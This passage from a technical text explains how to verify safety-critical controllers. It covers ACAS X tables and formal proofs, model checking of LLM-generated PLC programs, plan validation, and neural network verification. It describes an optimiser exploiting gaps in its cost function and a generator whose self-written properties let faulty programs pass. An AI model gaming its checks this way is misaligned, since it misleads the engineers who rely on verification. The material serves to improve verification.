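Here T is the expected total cost of giving advisory a in state s, with t seconds left until the aircraft are at the same horizontal position. The immediate cost is c, and s′ is the uncertain state one second later. At t = 0 the cost is that of a near collision if the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically, and zero otherwise. The computer calculates the values for t = 1 from those for t = 0, then t = 2 from t = 1, and so on up to t = 40. In 2012 this took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 MB. In flight, the system looks up its current state in the table once a second, interpolating between neighbouring entries.

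Minimising the expected penalty does not establish safety, because the best entry in such a table is not necessarily the safest. Suppose, for illustration, that a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an advisory a penalty of 1. If staying silent carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of a near collision, its expected penalty is 0.5, so the table selects silence even if an advisory would remove the risk completely. The designers want some of this silence, because pilots stop trusting a system that alerts them constantly.

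The plant includes the pilot here, since the table only provides advisories. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer note that earlier optimised logic assumed the pilot responds to every alert, and that the system can be less safe when pilots don't behave as assumed. In the version that von Essen and Giannakopoulou studied, a pilot who has not yet followed a first climb or descend advisory has a one in six chance of starting to do so each second. The 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany showed the need for such a model. One crew received a TCAS advisory to climb, but the pilot descended on a controller's instructions and hit an aircraft whose pilot was following a TCAS advisory. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, reversing the second aircraft's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the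 logic didn't allow it.

### Requirements outside the cost function

Much of the evaluation was done in simulation. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, tuned the system for safety and operational acceptability. The developers simulated large numbers of encounters, some based on recorded radar tracks, and MGHPCC's *ACAS X* puts the total at billions of virtual flight hours. Simulation can include realistic detail, but it tests only the states that arise in the simulated encounters.

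Von Essen and Giannakopoulou instead searched a whole discretised model for specific kinds of bad behaviour, starting with near collisions. From the worst starting state, the probability of a near collision was 6.9 × 10⁻⁴, but 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ if the pilot always reacted immediately, so nearly all of the risk in the model came from slow or absent responses.

They also found a region where the table gave no advisory although a collision was imminent, so the pilot's display would read "clear of conflict". When both aircraft were level and less than 100 feet apart in height, this began about 12 seconds before they met. They call it an artefact of the costs. The chance of getting into such a situation was at most 0.3%, which is some reassurance.

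The third behaviour was a *split advisory*, where the system gives an alert, withdraws it, and then gives another. In one case it told a descending pilot to climb, withdrew the alert two seconds later, and then told the pilot to descend. The cost function penalised direct reversals, but not reversals with a pause in the middle. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou suspect that the optimiser was avoiding the penalty by inserting the pause. If so, the cost function did not fully capture what the designers wanted, and evaluating the table by its total cost would not have revealed this.

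Von Essen and Giannakopoulou made the grid finer while keeping the same costs, expecting a safer table. The new tables scored better by giving significantly fewer alerts, but near collisions became significantly more likely. The researchers propose that experts first set targets for each quantity, including the probability of a near collision, and that an algorithm then search for costs that produce a table meeting all of them.

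### What Jeannin and colleagues proved

These checks still used much the same model of aircraft and pilots as the optimiser. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) built a separate one in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. Their property contains no costs and requires only that the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. No system can guarantee this from every state, because two aircraft may already be too close to escape. So for each advisory they worked out a *safe region*, the set of states from which following that advisory always avoids a near collision.

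Suppose two aircraft approach head-on, level and at the same altitude, and one pilot gets an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes an upward acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. The aircraft reaches the required rate after about 3 seconds, and from then on its height gain after t seconds is at least

25t − 25² / (2 × 8.05) ≈ 25t − 39 feet

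The aircraft is 100 feet higher after about 5.6 seconds. If the two aircraft are closing at 800 feet per second, the climb has to begin when they are about 5,000 feet apart, so that they are still 500 feet apart horizontally when the vertical gap reaches 100 feet. If the pilot first flies level for 5 seconds, the advisory has to come when they are about 9,000 feet apart. The full model is stricter, since it lets the aircraft accelerate in the wrong direction during the delay. As with the tank's 8.4 m, the result is a condition on the present state that ensures future safety.

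Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, give the longer account of the proofs, which they checked with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses the regions, gives the basic theorem in this form, with L for the safe region:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)\*] nocol

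If the encounter starts in the safe region, and in each round either a new advisory passes the test ?L or the old one stays in force (skip), then no near collision occurs. The square brackets mean "after every possible run", and the star allows any number of rounds. The pilot may choose any acceleration (acc) that complies with the advisory, so the theorem covers infinitely many trajectories. Another theorem accounts for the pilot's delay. The guarantee depends on the assumptions that the system has exact values for all positions and speeds, that neither aircraft turns, and that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed.

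The theorem is only about the regions, so Jeannin and colleagues then compared the ACAS X table with them. A program looked up the table's advisory for each of the about 648 billion states stored in version 13 and tested that advisory against the region. The later paper reports that this took about eight days on a cluster of ten machines. A state counted as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the test and another available advisory would have passed.

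With a 3-second pilot delay, Jeannin and colleagues found about 15 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the states. The other 97.7% were not all safe, because they include states where no advisory passes. The 2.3% is also calculated from too large a total. The 2016 paper reports similar numbers of counterexamples but explains that the comparison covered only the roughly 196 billion states with no advisory already in force. Counterexamples make up nearly 8% of those states.

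### Counterexamples, real and apparent

In one counterexample, the aircraft is climbing at 50 feet per second towards an intruder 1,200 feet above it, which is descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second, so they pass each other after about 22 seconds. If neither pilot does anything, they cross altitudes well before then and are about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they pass. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". The aircraft levels off after gaining 155 feet, while the intruder descends about 1,110 feet, and they pass with only 66 feet of vertical separation. Jeannin and colleagues traced this largely to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began to correct it. In a similar case, the ACAS X team had found the fault independently through simulation.

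Many of the other counterexamples were false alarms. ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it if the danger grows, but the first analysis assumed the pilot follows one advisory forever. After the designers objected, Jeannin and colleagues defined an advisory as *safeable* if it is safe or later advisories can still make it safe. This definition reduced the number of counterexamples from billions to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

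The remaining counterexamples were more worrying. In one, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 feet higher and descending faster. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. A later advisory can require a vertical rate of at most 2,500 feet per minute, which is too slow to stay clear, whereas an immediate advisory to climb would have worked. But a counterexample doesn't prove that a collision would follow, because the regions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary.

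Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. It covers the stored states but not those in between, where interpolation can select an advisory that isn't the best one at any neighbouring point. It also omits the adjustments the full system makes in flight, for example near the ground. The regions do not depend on the table, so they still apply when the developers generate a new version. Other researchers have adapted them to neural-network versions of such tables.

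### Finding mistakes in the requirement

An omitted hazard is the hardest mistake to find, because every check can pass despite the omission. The tank's property allows the tank to run dry, which might destroy a pump. The property in the ACAS X proofs leaves out the ground. Engineers look for such gaps by asking what would happen if each command came too early, too late, not at all or when it was not needed. Accident records also help, as the Überlingen collision did by exposing the assumption that pilots obey. Studying the policy with no particular property in mind can reveal gaps too. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou noticed the silent region on a plot of the table before writing a formal property to measure it. They found such plots and example encounters more useful than the formal checking.

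A policy can also satisfy a property trivially. One that never opens the valve will never overflow the tank. A speaker quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation made the same point about collision avoidance, saying that a perfectly safe system could alert pilots all the time. The team can detect this problem by running the check on a useless policy. If that policy passes, the team needs a second requirement, such as opening the valve whenever the level falls below 4 m.

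The assumptions may also contradict each other, in which case no behaviour satisfies them and every policy passes. Jeannin and colleagues guarded against a related problem by always letting the modelled system keep its current advisory. Without that option, the model could get stuck and pass the check only because it had no runs in which a collision could occur. To catch such errors, a team can use the checker to find one example of normal operation that satisfies all the assumptions, and then submit a policy known to be bad. A tank program that closes the valve at 8.9 m can let the level reach almost 9.5 m, so if it passes the check, the statement or the model is wrong.

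The last mistake is to copy the requirement from the generator's objective. If the tank's optimiser is penalised for each second above 9 m, and the requirement is that the average penalty must be small, then the check mostly confirms that the optimiser reduced its penalty. Brief overflows may remain because they add little to the average. The same problem can arise when one language model writes both the requirement and the program. An assessor can detect copying by checking whether each requirement comes from a hazard or from the reward. Another test is whether the requirement would stay the same if the developers retuned the reward, as it should. The split advisories and the finer grids also show the value of measuring things that the objective leaves out.

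Copying the plant model is just as risky, since an error in it would affect the generator and the checker in the same way. A separate model, like the one Jeannin and colleagues built, reduces this risk. They later discussed with the developers whether to put the safe regions into the optimisation, with a prohibitive penalty for any advisory outside them. That would probably make the table safer, but it would weaken the regions as an independent check, because the optimiser could exploit any mistake in them.

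## Checking policies written as programs, tables or plans

Once a team has a requirement and a separate model of the plant, it can automate most of the checking of a readable policy. For a program, engineers often use *model checking*, in which a tool searches every situation that the program and the plant can reach together.

### A tank program that closes too late

Suppose a language model writes a program for the water tank that closes the valve when the level is 8.5 m or more, opens it when the level is below 4 m, and otherwise leaves it alone. The program compiles and reads well, but the closing threshold should have been 8.4 m. Whether the tank overflows depends on when the one-second samples fall. About half of all fills end safely, so an engineer who tries the program once may well see nothing wrong.

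To model-check the program, the team first translates it and the plant into states and transitions. A *state* records everything that determines what can happen next, which here is the level in whole centimetres and whether the valve is open, closing with 2 seconds left, closing with 1 second left, or closed. For levels up to 10 m, this gives about 4,000 states. A *transition* is one second of operation, in which the program reads the level and issues a command, and the level then rises by 20 cm unless the valve is closed. When the valve is closed, the level falls at a rate the assumptions don't specify, so the model contains a separate transition for each possible drop.

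The team then writes the property in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about how things change over time:

G (level ≤ 900)

The operator G means "at every moment from now on", and F means "now or at some later moment". The requirement that a nearly empty tank should refill becomes G (level < 400 → F valve open). F sets no deadline, so a program that waited a year to open the valve would satisfy this formula. For a shutdown valve with a 2-second limit, the engineers have to add an explicit count of the seconds.

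The tool starts from every permitted state, with the level at 8 m or below, and follows all the transitions. It remembers the states it has seen and stops when no new ones appear. If it reaches a state that violates the property, it prints the path that led there, called a *counterexample*:

| Time | Level | Command | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 7.89 m | open | open |
| 1 s | 8.09 m | open | open |
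| 2 s | 8.29 m | open | open |
| 3 s | 8.49 m | open | open |
| 4 s | 8.69 m | close | starts to close |
| 5 s | 8.89 m | close | closing |
| 6 s | 9.09 m | close | closed |

An engineer reads the table from the bottom up. The level is too high at 6 seconds because the valve started to close at 4 seconds, and it started then because a reading of 8.49 m was just under the threshold. Every change in the water level obeys the plant assumptions, so the fault is in the program. If the level had jumped by 30 cm in a second, the fault would have been in the model.

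With the threshold at 8.4 m, the search finishes without finding a violation, so the property holds in the model for any length of time. Some tools search only a fixed number of steps, and one limited to five seconds would have missed the earlier counterexample, which takes six.

The translation can also hide the fault. On a 10 cm grid, the highest level below 8.5 m is 8.4 m, which leads to 8.6 m and then to exactly 9 m, so the faulty program passes. The 1 cm grid has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If a language model receives the counterexample and lowers the program's threshold 1 cm at a time, it will stop at 8.41 m, the first value that passes. A real level of 8.405 m would then lead to 9.005 m, which is over the limit.

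A sound checker avoids this by letting each grid value stand for the whole interval up to the next one. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024), a specification on mathematical techniques for safety software, includes in its definition of *abstract interpretation*, a family of such methods, the guarantee that the analysis never reports that a property holds when it doesn't. However, the analysis raises false alarms when the intervals are wide.

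The other difficulty is the number of states. Ten extra on-off signals would raise the tank's 4,000 states to about 4 million, and a single 32-bit variable can take more than 4 billion values. Many checkers therefore represent large sets of states as formulas instead of listing each state.

### Language models with a verifier in the loop

Researchers have connected language models to these tools since 2024, mostly for Structured Text, a Pascal-like language for logic controllers. The language model writes a program, a compiler and sometimes a model checker examine it, and the language model uses the errors they report to try again. A common checker is PLCverif, which according to *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) comes from the physics laboratory CERN and has been in production since 2019. It translates Siemens controller code for one of several checking engines and lets engineers state properties by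 filling in sentence templates.

*LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024), which describes the first of these systems, reports that the method raised the share of 40 test files that compiled from 47% to 72%. The pipeline also ran a model checker, but the language model translated the requirements into the checker's input language and produced the model of the program to be checked. A mistake in that translation could make the check pass for a model that does not match the program.

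Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Agents4PLC*, had PLCverif translate the code itself. They published 23 tasks with human-written properties, although their system can have a language model write the properties if the user supplies none. One of the patterns requires, in effect, that the lamp be on at the end of a controller cycle if button 1 is on and button 2 is off at that point. The "verifiable rate" they reported counts programs that the tool could turn into a checkable model, whether or not they met the properties.

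*AutoPLC* (2024) adds libraries of vendor-specific examples, because controller manufacturers use different dialects of the language. In *SemaPLC* (2026), Tu, Wang and colleagues, who work mainly at the manufacturers Midea and KUKA, compared these systems with their own on 117 tasks, using seven current language models. They did not give their system the properties used for final scoring.

| Study | Tasks | Who wrote the properties | Compiled | Verified |
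|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakih and colleagues | 40 files | the language model | 72.5% | no rate for the 40 files |
| Liu and colleagues, best model | 16 easy, 7 medium | people | 100% | 50% easy, 28.6% medium |
| *AutoPLC* | the same 23 | people | over 90%, on its own tasks | 78% |
| Tu and colleagues, average of seven models | 117 | from Agents4PLC, after engineers revised them | 99.2% | 72.6% |

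The rows cover different models and tasks, so they don't show steady progress. On the 117 tasks, the average verified rate was 63.9% for Agents4PLC, 62.4% for AutoPLC and 30.2% for LLM4PLC. The best single result was 82.1%, for the new system with GPT-5.5.

An assessor would also have to require every property to hold, because Tu and colleagues, following Liu and colleagues, count a program as "verified" if at least 80% of its properties do. The 117 tasks have 607 properties, about five each, so a typical program can violate one and still count as verified. For the tank, that property could be the overflow limit.

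Engineers who audited the 117 tasks found defects in the properties for 43 of them, including wrong constants, contradictions and statements that are true of any program. Even human-written properties therefore need review.

Some of the failures, however, come from the checker. A property counts as failed when the tool reaches no verdict, which happened for all 174 properties of the 32 programs with timers in a separate sample. Many safety functions need a timer. *ESBMC-Arduino* describes another line of tools that model timers and counters cycle by cycle, so the limitation is in this toolchain and not in model checking itself.

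The most transferable part of Tu and colleagues' design may be how it tracks versions. Any edit to the program cancels every earlier verdict, and the system compares the digital fingerprint of the delivered file with that of the version that last compiled. An assessor likewise needs to link evidence to a frozen version, especially when a generator may make dozens of small repairs in an hour.

### Programs that pass and still fail

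A checker with no plant model has to assume that the sensor can show any value at any time. It can prove that a reading of 8.4 m or more always produces a command to close, but it can't prove anything about the water itself. Most of the properties checked in this research likewise relate readings to commands, so several groups have studied how the accepted programs behave when run.

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared every output of generated programs with those of hidden reference programs after every controller cycle, on 301 tasks. Across eight language models and four ways of using them, 84% of the attempts compiled but only 72% matched the reference throughout. In one example, a program has to shift a row of four bits by one place and put a new bit in the first place. The generated version copies the new bit into the first place, then the first into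 the second, and so on, which fills the whole row with the new bit. A reset two cycles later hides the mistake, so a test that looks only at the final outputs passes. Such a test would have missed 98 of the 157 wrong programs studied in detail.

Requiring an exact match counts harmless rounding differences as failures, but only 3 of the 157 failures were of that kind. More often, the programs updated outputs wrongly, made arithmetic or boundary errors, or called timers in the wrong order.

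*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead connects the programs to a simulated plant. One program commands a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then lifts. If the gripper is slow but within its permitted range, the lift rises without the workpiece. GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy cases but only 24.5% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. In the hard motion-control cases, 65% of its executed runs broke a safety constraint. Adding the generation-and-verification systems did not consistently improve the results, but the researchers had adapted those systems and limited their budgets, so the originals might do better.

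In one of their failures, a program written by the Agents4PLC system passed its formal checks but could never finish its task, which was to hand a workpiece to a receiver. The program waits for confirmation that the receiver has the workpiece before letting go, but the receiver can confirm only after the gripper has let go. Agents4PLC had also generated the properties to be checked, which contained the same misunderstanding. If someone else had written the plant model and added the property that the workpiece eventually arrives, model checking would have returned a counterexample in which the gripper waits forever.

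### Tables

A computer can check a table entry by entry, as Jeannin and colleagues did for ACAS X, but the controller rarely uses the entries alone. Suppose the tank's policy is a table with one row per metre, where 1 means open and 0 means closed. The entry is correctly 1 at 8 m, where the valve may be open, and 0 at 9 m, where it must be closed. Between these levels, the controller interpolates linearly and closes the valve when the result is 0.5 or less. The valve therefore stays open until the reading reaches 8.5 m, which can overflow the tank even though every entry in the table is correct.

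The check therefore has to include the lookup code. For some properties, this adds little work. With linear interpolation, a value between two entries cannot exceed the larger one, so if every stored pitch command is at most 10 degrees, every interpolated command is too. For properties about when a command switches, the checker has to examine the whole interval between neighbouring entries.

### Plans

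A plan is the easiest of these forms to check, because it has only one path. Planning researchers usually write the possible actions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which gives each action its *preconditions*, the facts that must be true before it, and its *effects*, the facts it changes. A simplified model for starting a pump might contain three actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
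|---|---|---|
| Open inlet | none | the inlet is open |
| Start pump | the inlet is open, the outlet is closed | the pump is running |
| Open outlet | the pump is running | the outlet is open |

VAL, the standard plan checker, dates from 2004. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) explains that VAL tests each action's preconditions as it carries out the plan, then tests whether the final state satisfies the goal. Suppose a pump is off, its inlet and outlet valves are closed, and the goal is a running pump with an open outlet. The plan "open inlet, start pump, open outlet" passes. The plan "start pump, open inlet, open outlet" fails at its first action because the inlet is still closed, and VAL reports that action. A 20-step plan needs 20 precondition tests, however long the planner took to find it, so VAL can also check each new plan during operation.

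The result covers one starting state and assumes that every action works. If the inlet valve sticks, the plan still counts as valid, but the pump runs dry. The program that carries out the plan therefore has to confirm each step's effect with a sensor before starting the next, and that program needs its own verification.

In recent work with language models, the checker is usually the simplest component, and the difficulties lie in the parts around it. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) runs VAL against action descriptions that the researchers treat as ground truth. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), a language model also writes the action descriptions, and VAL and a conventional planner give feedback on them. If a model writes the description for the pump and leaves out the precondition that the inlet is open, the plan "start pump, open outlet" passes, because it reaches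 the goal and breaks no stated rule. VAL can find syntax errors in such a description, but it cannot check whether the description matches a real pump.

A language model may also write an action that doesn't exist. The checker in *LexiCon* (2025) replaces it with the valid action with the closest spelling. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but in a plant with valves 12 and 13, the closest spelling could name the wrong valve. For certification, the checker should reject the plan, or the team should freeze the corrected version and install only that version.

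Some teams can't use VAL. *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) needed PDDL features that VAL didn't support, and *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) used a custom program that makes the same tests. A new checker is short, but the rules on tool qualification require evidence that it works correctly before anyone relies on it. The checker's verdict is also weaker evidence about a planner whose developers used a validator to choose its training answers, as *ProtoReasoning* (2025) did with VAL.

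### Turning a neural policy into a decision tree

A team can train a readable policy to imitate a neural network, which isn't readable itself. One such policy is a *decision tree*, a series of questions such as "is the level at least 8.4 m?" in which each answer leads to another question or to a command. In 2018 Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published a method called VIPER that extracts such a tree from a trained network.

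A tree fitted only to records of the network's own runs, which is the simplest approach, will make small mistakes that lead it into states the network never visited, where the tree has no examples to imitate. VIPER deals with this by building on an earlier algorithm, DAgger. The current tree runs the plant, the network's command for each state the tree reached is added to the training set, and the next tree trains on the enlarged set. VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong command does more harm. For the tank, a reading of 8.4 m would get much more weight than one of 5 m.

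The resulting tree is much easier to verify. Each path through it ends at a *leaf*, which covers a box-shaped region of the inputs and gives one command for the whole box. Bastani and colleagues combined the boxes with equations for the plant and passed them to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist. If the formulas describe an unsafe state, proving that no values satisfy them proves safety. *VESPA* (2026) notes that a network's regions are harder to handle because their boundaries are slanted. It also describes later tools built specifically for trees, including one that covers an unlimited number of steps. *VESPA*'s own method starts from a trained tree, searches for unsafe states and changes the tree when it finds them.

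Trees usually lose some performance. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) explains that a small tree which imitates a complex policy can perform poorly because it uses its limited capacity badly, for example by copying distinctions that hardly affect the result. Methods that search directly for a good small tree can do significantly better than VIPER. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), raising the limit on VIPER trees from 5 to 8 questions per path increased the average reward from 457 to 480 on one control task and from 0.456 to 0.801 on one navigation task, but made no difference on two other navigation tasks. VIPER also cannot handle continuous environments, which seems to rule out a pitch command that can take any value.

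Researchers often report a tree's *fidelity*, the share of states in which it gives the same command as the network. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), for example, measures it on 20,000 states that the tree didn't train on. High fidelity is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a network closes the tank's valve at 8.4 m and the tree closes it at 8.45 m. They agree on 99% of readings spread evenly between 4 m and 9 m, but the tree lets the level reach almost 9.05 m.

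For the same reason, a proof about the tree does not carry over to the network. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a tree as a stand-in to help explain a policy's behavior, which is fine for that purpose. If the team wants certification credit for the proof, it has to install the tree instead of the network. The network is then only part of the generator, and nobody has to show that it agrees with the tree.

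### When a readable form stops helping

The trees in the multi-agent study had about 1,800 questions when each path was limited to 15 questions, and about 4,200 when the limit was 20. At a minute per question, a reviewer would need 70 hours to read the larger tree and would still have little idea of how it behaves as a whole. A solver can check such a tree against stated properties, but a team that relies on the solver loses the chance for a person to notice something nobody thought to state, as someone did with the silent region in the ACAS X table.

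Similarly, the generated programs that most need careful review are the hardest to review, because longer programs are more likely to be wrong. Chen and colleagues found that, when the models wrote programs directly, 87% were correct on tasks whose reference program had at most 20 lines, but only 49% were correct on tasks where it had more than 80. IEC notes that a proof may exist but be too complex for an assessor to check reliably, which is another reason to have a small, trusted program check it.

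Readable code can also hide a fault in how the machine handles numbers. Suppose the tank has four level sensors that report in millimetres, and the program adds the readings and divides by four. Every reviewer will recognise this as an average. But a standard integer on these controllers has 16 bits and can't exceed 32,767. At 8.4 m the sum is 33,600, which on many machines wraps round to −31,936, giving an average of about −8 m. The program therefore treats the tank as empty and opens the valve. A model checker that uses whole numbers of unlimited size will pass this program, just as the earlier proof about u missed the not-a-number value. The team has to choose a checker that reproduces the controller's number formats, and then test the compiled program on the real controller with the tank nearly full.

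A decision tree with thousands of tests is little easier for a person to review than the network it came from, although its box-shaped regions are easier for a solver to check. If a shorter tree controls the plant noticeably worse, the team may do better to keep the network and check it directly.

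## Checking what a neural network controller outputs

If a team keeps the network, the code left to review is only a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies a simple function. The same loop can run a good network or a dangerous one, because they differ only in their weights.

Here is a very small network for the water tank, with the level x in metres as its only input:

y = 1 − ReLU(x − 7) + 0.5 × ReLU(x − 8)

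The controller commands the valve open when y is positive and closed otherwise. The *rectified linear unit* (ReLU) is a common choice for the simple function. It returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Each ReLU in the formula is one neuron, and a neuron is *active* when its input is positive. A reviewer can usefully confirm that the code computes this formula, but the 7, the 8 and the 0.5 came from training and don't appear in any requirement.

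### Full coverage from one test

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a demanding form of structural coverage, requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own, as *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains. For the rule "close the valve if the level is high or the alarm is on", three tests are enough: one where neither condition is true, one where only the level is high, and one where only the alarm is on.

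A network contains no such rules, so researchers have proposed counting neurons instead. Under *neuron coverage*, as *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines it, every hidden neuron has to be active in at least one test. A single test of the tank network at 8.5 m activates both neurons, so coverage is complete, and the test passes because y is −0.25. Now suppose training had instead produced this network:

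y = 1 − ReLU(x − 7) + 3 × ReLU(x − 8.4)

The same test again activates both neurons and passes, with y at −0.2. But this network opens the valve at every level above 8.6 m.

Stricter coverage measures have other problems. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) says full MC/DC coverage is trivial for networks that use tanh, a smooth curve with no separate cases, and intractable for networks that use ReLU. It also questions whether covering the inside of a network has much direct benefit, since nobody can determine what an individual neuron means. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) predicts that certification procedures will adopt such measures because they resemble the established ones. That resemblance is a poor reason to give certification credit for them if one test can reach 100% coverage and still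 miss the fault.

At low assurance levels, testing may still be enough. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel argue in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* that a network that reads runway signs aloud to a pilot can meet the level D objectives through tests, reviews of the requirements and training data, and an analysis of test coverage. They would put the same network at level A or B if it guided an aircraft with no pilot.

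### Proving a property over a region

The alternative is to prove that every input in a chosen region gives an output in an allowed set, whatever happens inside the network. Mandal, Amir and colleagues, in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, write the question as

P(x) → Q(N(x)) for every input x

Here N is the network, P describes the input region and Q describes the allowed outputs. Most tools look for an input that satisfies P but gives an output that violates Q. If a tool finds one, anyone can confirm the violation by running the network on that input. If the tool proves that none exists, the property holds.

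For the tank, P is "x is between 8.4 and 9" and Q is "y is negative". The simplest method, *interval arithmetic*, finds the smallest and largest value of each term separately. Over this region ReLU(x − 7) is at least 1.4 and ReLU(x − 8) is at most 1, so y is at most 1 − 1.4 + 0.5 = 0.1. This is inconclusive, because the network might output something positive or the limit might be too loose.

In fact it is too loose, because it combines the first neuron's value at 8.4 m with the second neuron's value at 9 m, and the level cannot be both at once. Splitting the region at 8.7 m reduces the mismatch:

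| Levels | ReLU(x − 7) is at least | ReLU(x − 8) is at most | y is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 to 9 m | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 8.4 to 8.7 m | 1.4 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| 8.7 to 9 m | 1.7 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

Both halves have a negative upper limit, so the property holds for every level in the region, including the infinitely many that testing would not cover.

A better method needs no split. Both neurons are active throughout the region, so each ReLU can be replaced by its input, and the x terms can be added up before anyone looks for the largest value:

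y = 1 − (x − 7) + 0.5 × (x − 8) = 4 − 0.5x

This has a maximum of −0.2, at 8.4 m. The same calculation on the faulty network gives y = 2x − 17.2, which is 0.8 at 9 m, so it immediately produces a counterexample.

These proofs cover only the controller's commands. Whether the water stays below 9 m also depends on the valve and the tank, as the next section explains.

### Exact solving and its worst case

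In a larger network, many neurons are active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others. An exact solver can treat each of these undecided neurons as two cases. The neuron's output is zero if it is inactive and equals its input if it is active. Once every neuron has a case, all the equations are linear, and standard methods can quickly determine whether any input in the region violates the property. But n undecided neurons can give 2ⁿ combinations of cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

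A cleverer algorithm can avoid most of these combinations most of the time. Probably none can do so every time, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. If 1 means true and 0 means false, the neuron ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 0 when the statement "a is true, or b is false, or c is true" holds and 1 when it doesn't. With one such neuron for each statement in the puzzle, the outputs add up to zero exactly when all the statements are true. A few more neurons rule out in-between inputs such as 0.5. Checking whether any input makes the total zero then means checking whether the puzzle has a solution.

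Computer scientists call such problems *NP-complete*. Anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most researchers doubt that such a method exists. NP-completeness describes the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test networks that encode puzzles of this kind. The networks have up to 100 inputs, and the organisers knew the answers in advance. Four of the competing tools solved all the puzzles.

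### Bound propagation, then branch and bound

*Bound propagation* calculates limits for each layer from those of the previous layer, as interval arithmetic does, but the better versions keep the linear terms. An undecided neuron has no single linear formula, so the tool bounds its output between two straight lines.

Suppose an engineer wants an upper limit on y for levels from 7.5 to 9 m, where the tank network's second neuron is inactive below 8 m and active above. Over this range, ReLU(x − 8) never rises above the line from 0 at 7.5 m to 1 at 9 m, which is (x − 7.5)/1.5. Therefore

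y ≤ 8 − x + 0.5 × (x − 7.5)/1.5

The right-hand side is largest at 7.5 m, where it is 0.5. Interval arithmetic would have given a limit of 1. The network outputs 0.5 at 7.5 m, so the limit of 0.5 is exact. Usually, though, the limit is somewhat higher than the network's true maximum, and the gap accumulates from layer to layer.

If the limits don't settle the question, the tool *branches*. It either splits the input region in two or considers separately the cases where an undecided neuron is active and inactive. Then it calculates new limits for each part, drops the parts it has proved and branches again on the rest. This method, called *branch and bound*, ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. Splitting the input region works well when there are few inputs. But halving the range of each of the 3,072 colour values in a small image just once would give 2³⁰⁷² parts, so tools for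 large networks branch on neurons instead.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

The collision-avoidance networks that became the standard test for these methods were first built to save memory. ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, used a table of more than 2 GB, and its developers worried about fitting it into certified hardware. A set of 45 neural networks could replace the table in less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. It takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

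Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks at a time when the tools they knew of could handle only about 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Their solver extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear constraints. It lets a neuron's input and output disagree for a while, repairs the disagreements one by one, and splits a neuron into cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others. Some of the results were:

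| Situation and property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, timeout for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | proved | 8 and 3.5 hours |
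| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | not given |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

The 35 violations in the second row were acceptable because the property was too strict. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they can advise a turn even when the intruder is far away. The violation in the last row was a real fault, where the network's output differed from that of the table it was meant to replace. Simulations had also revealed this difference, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

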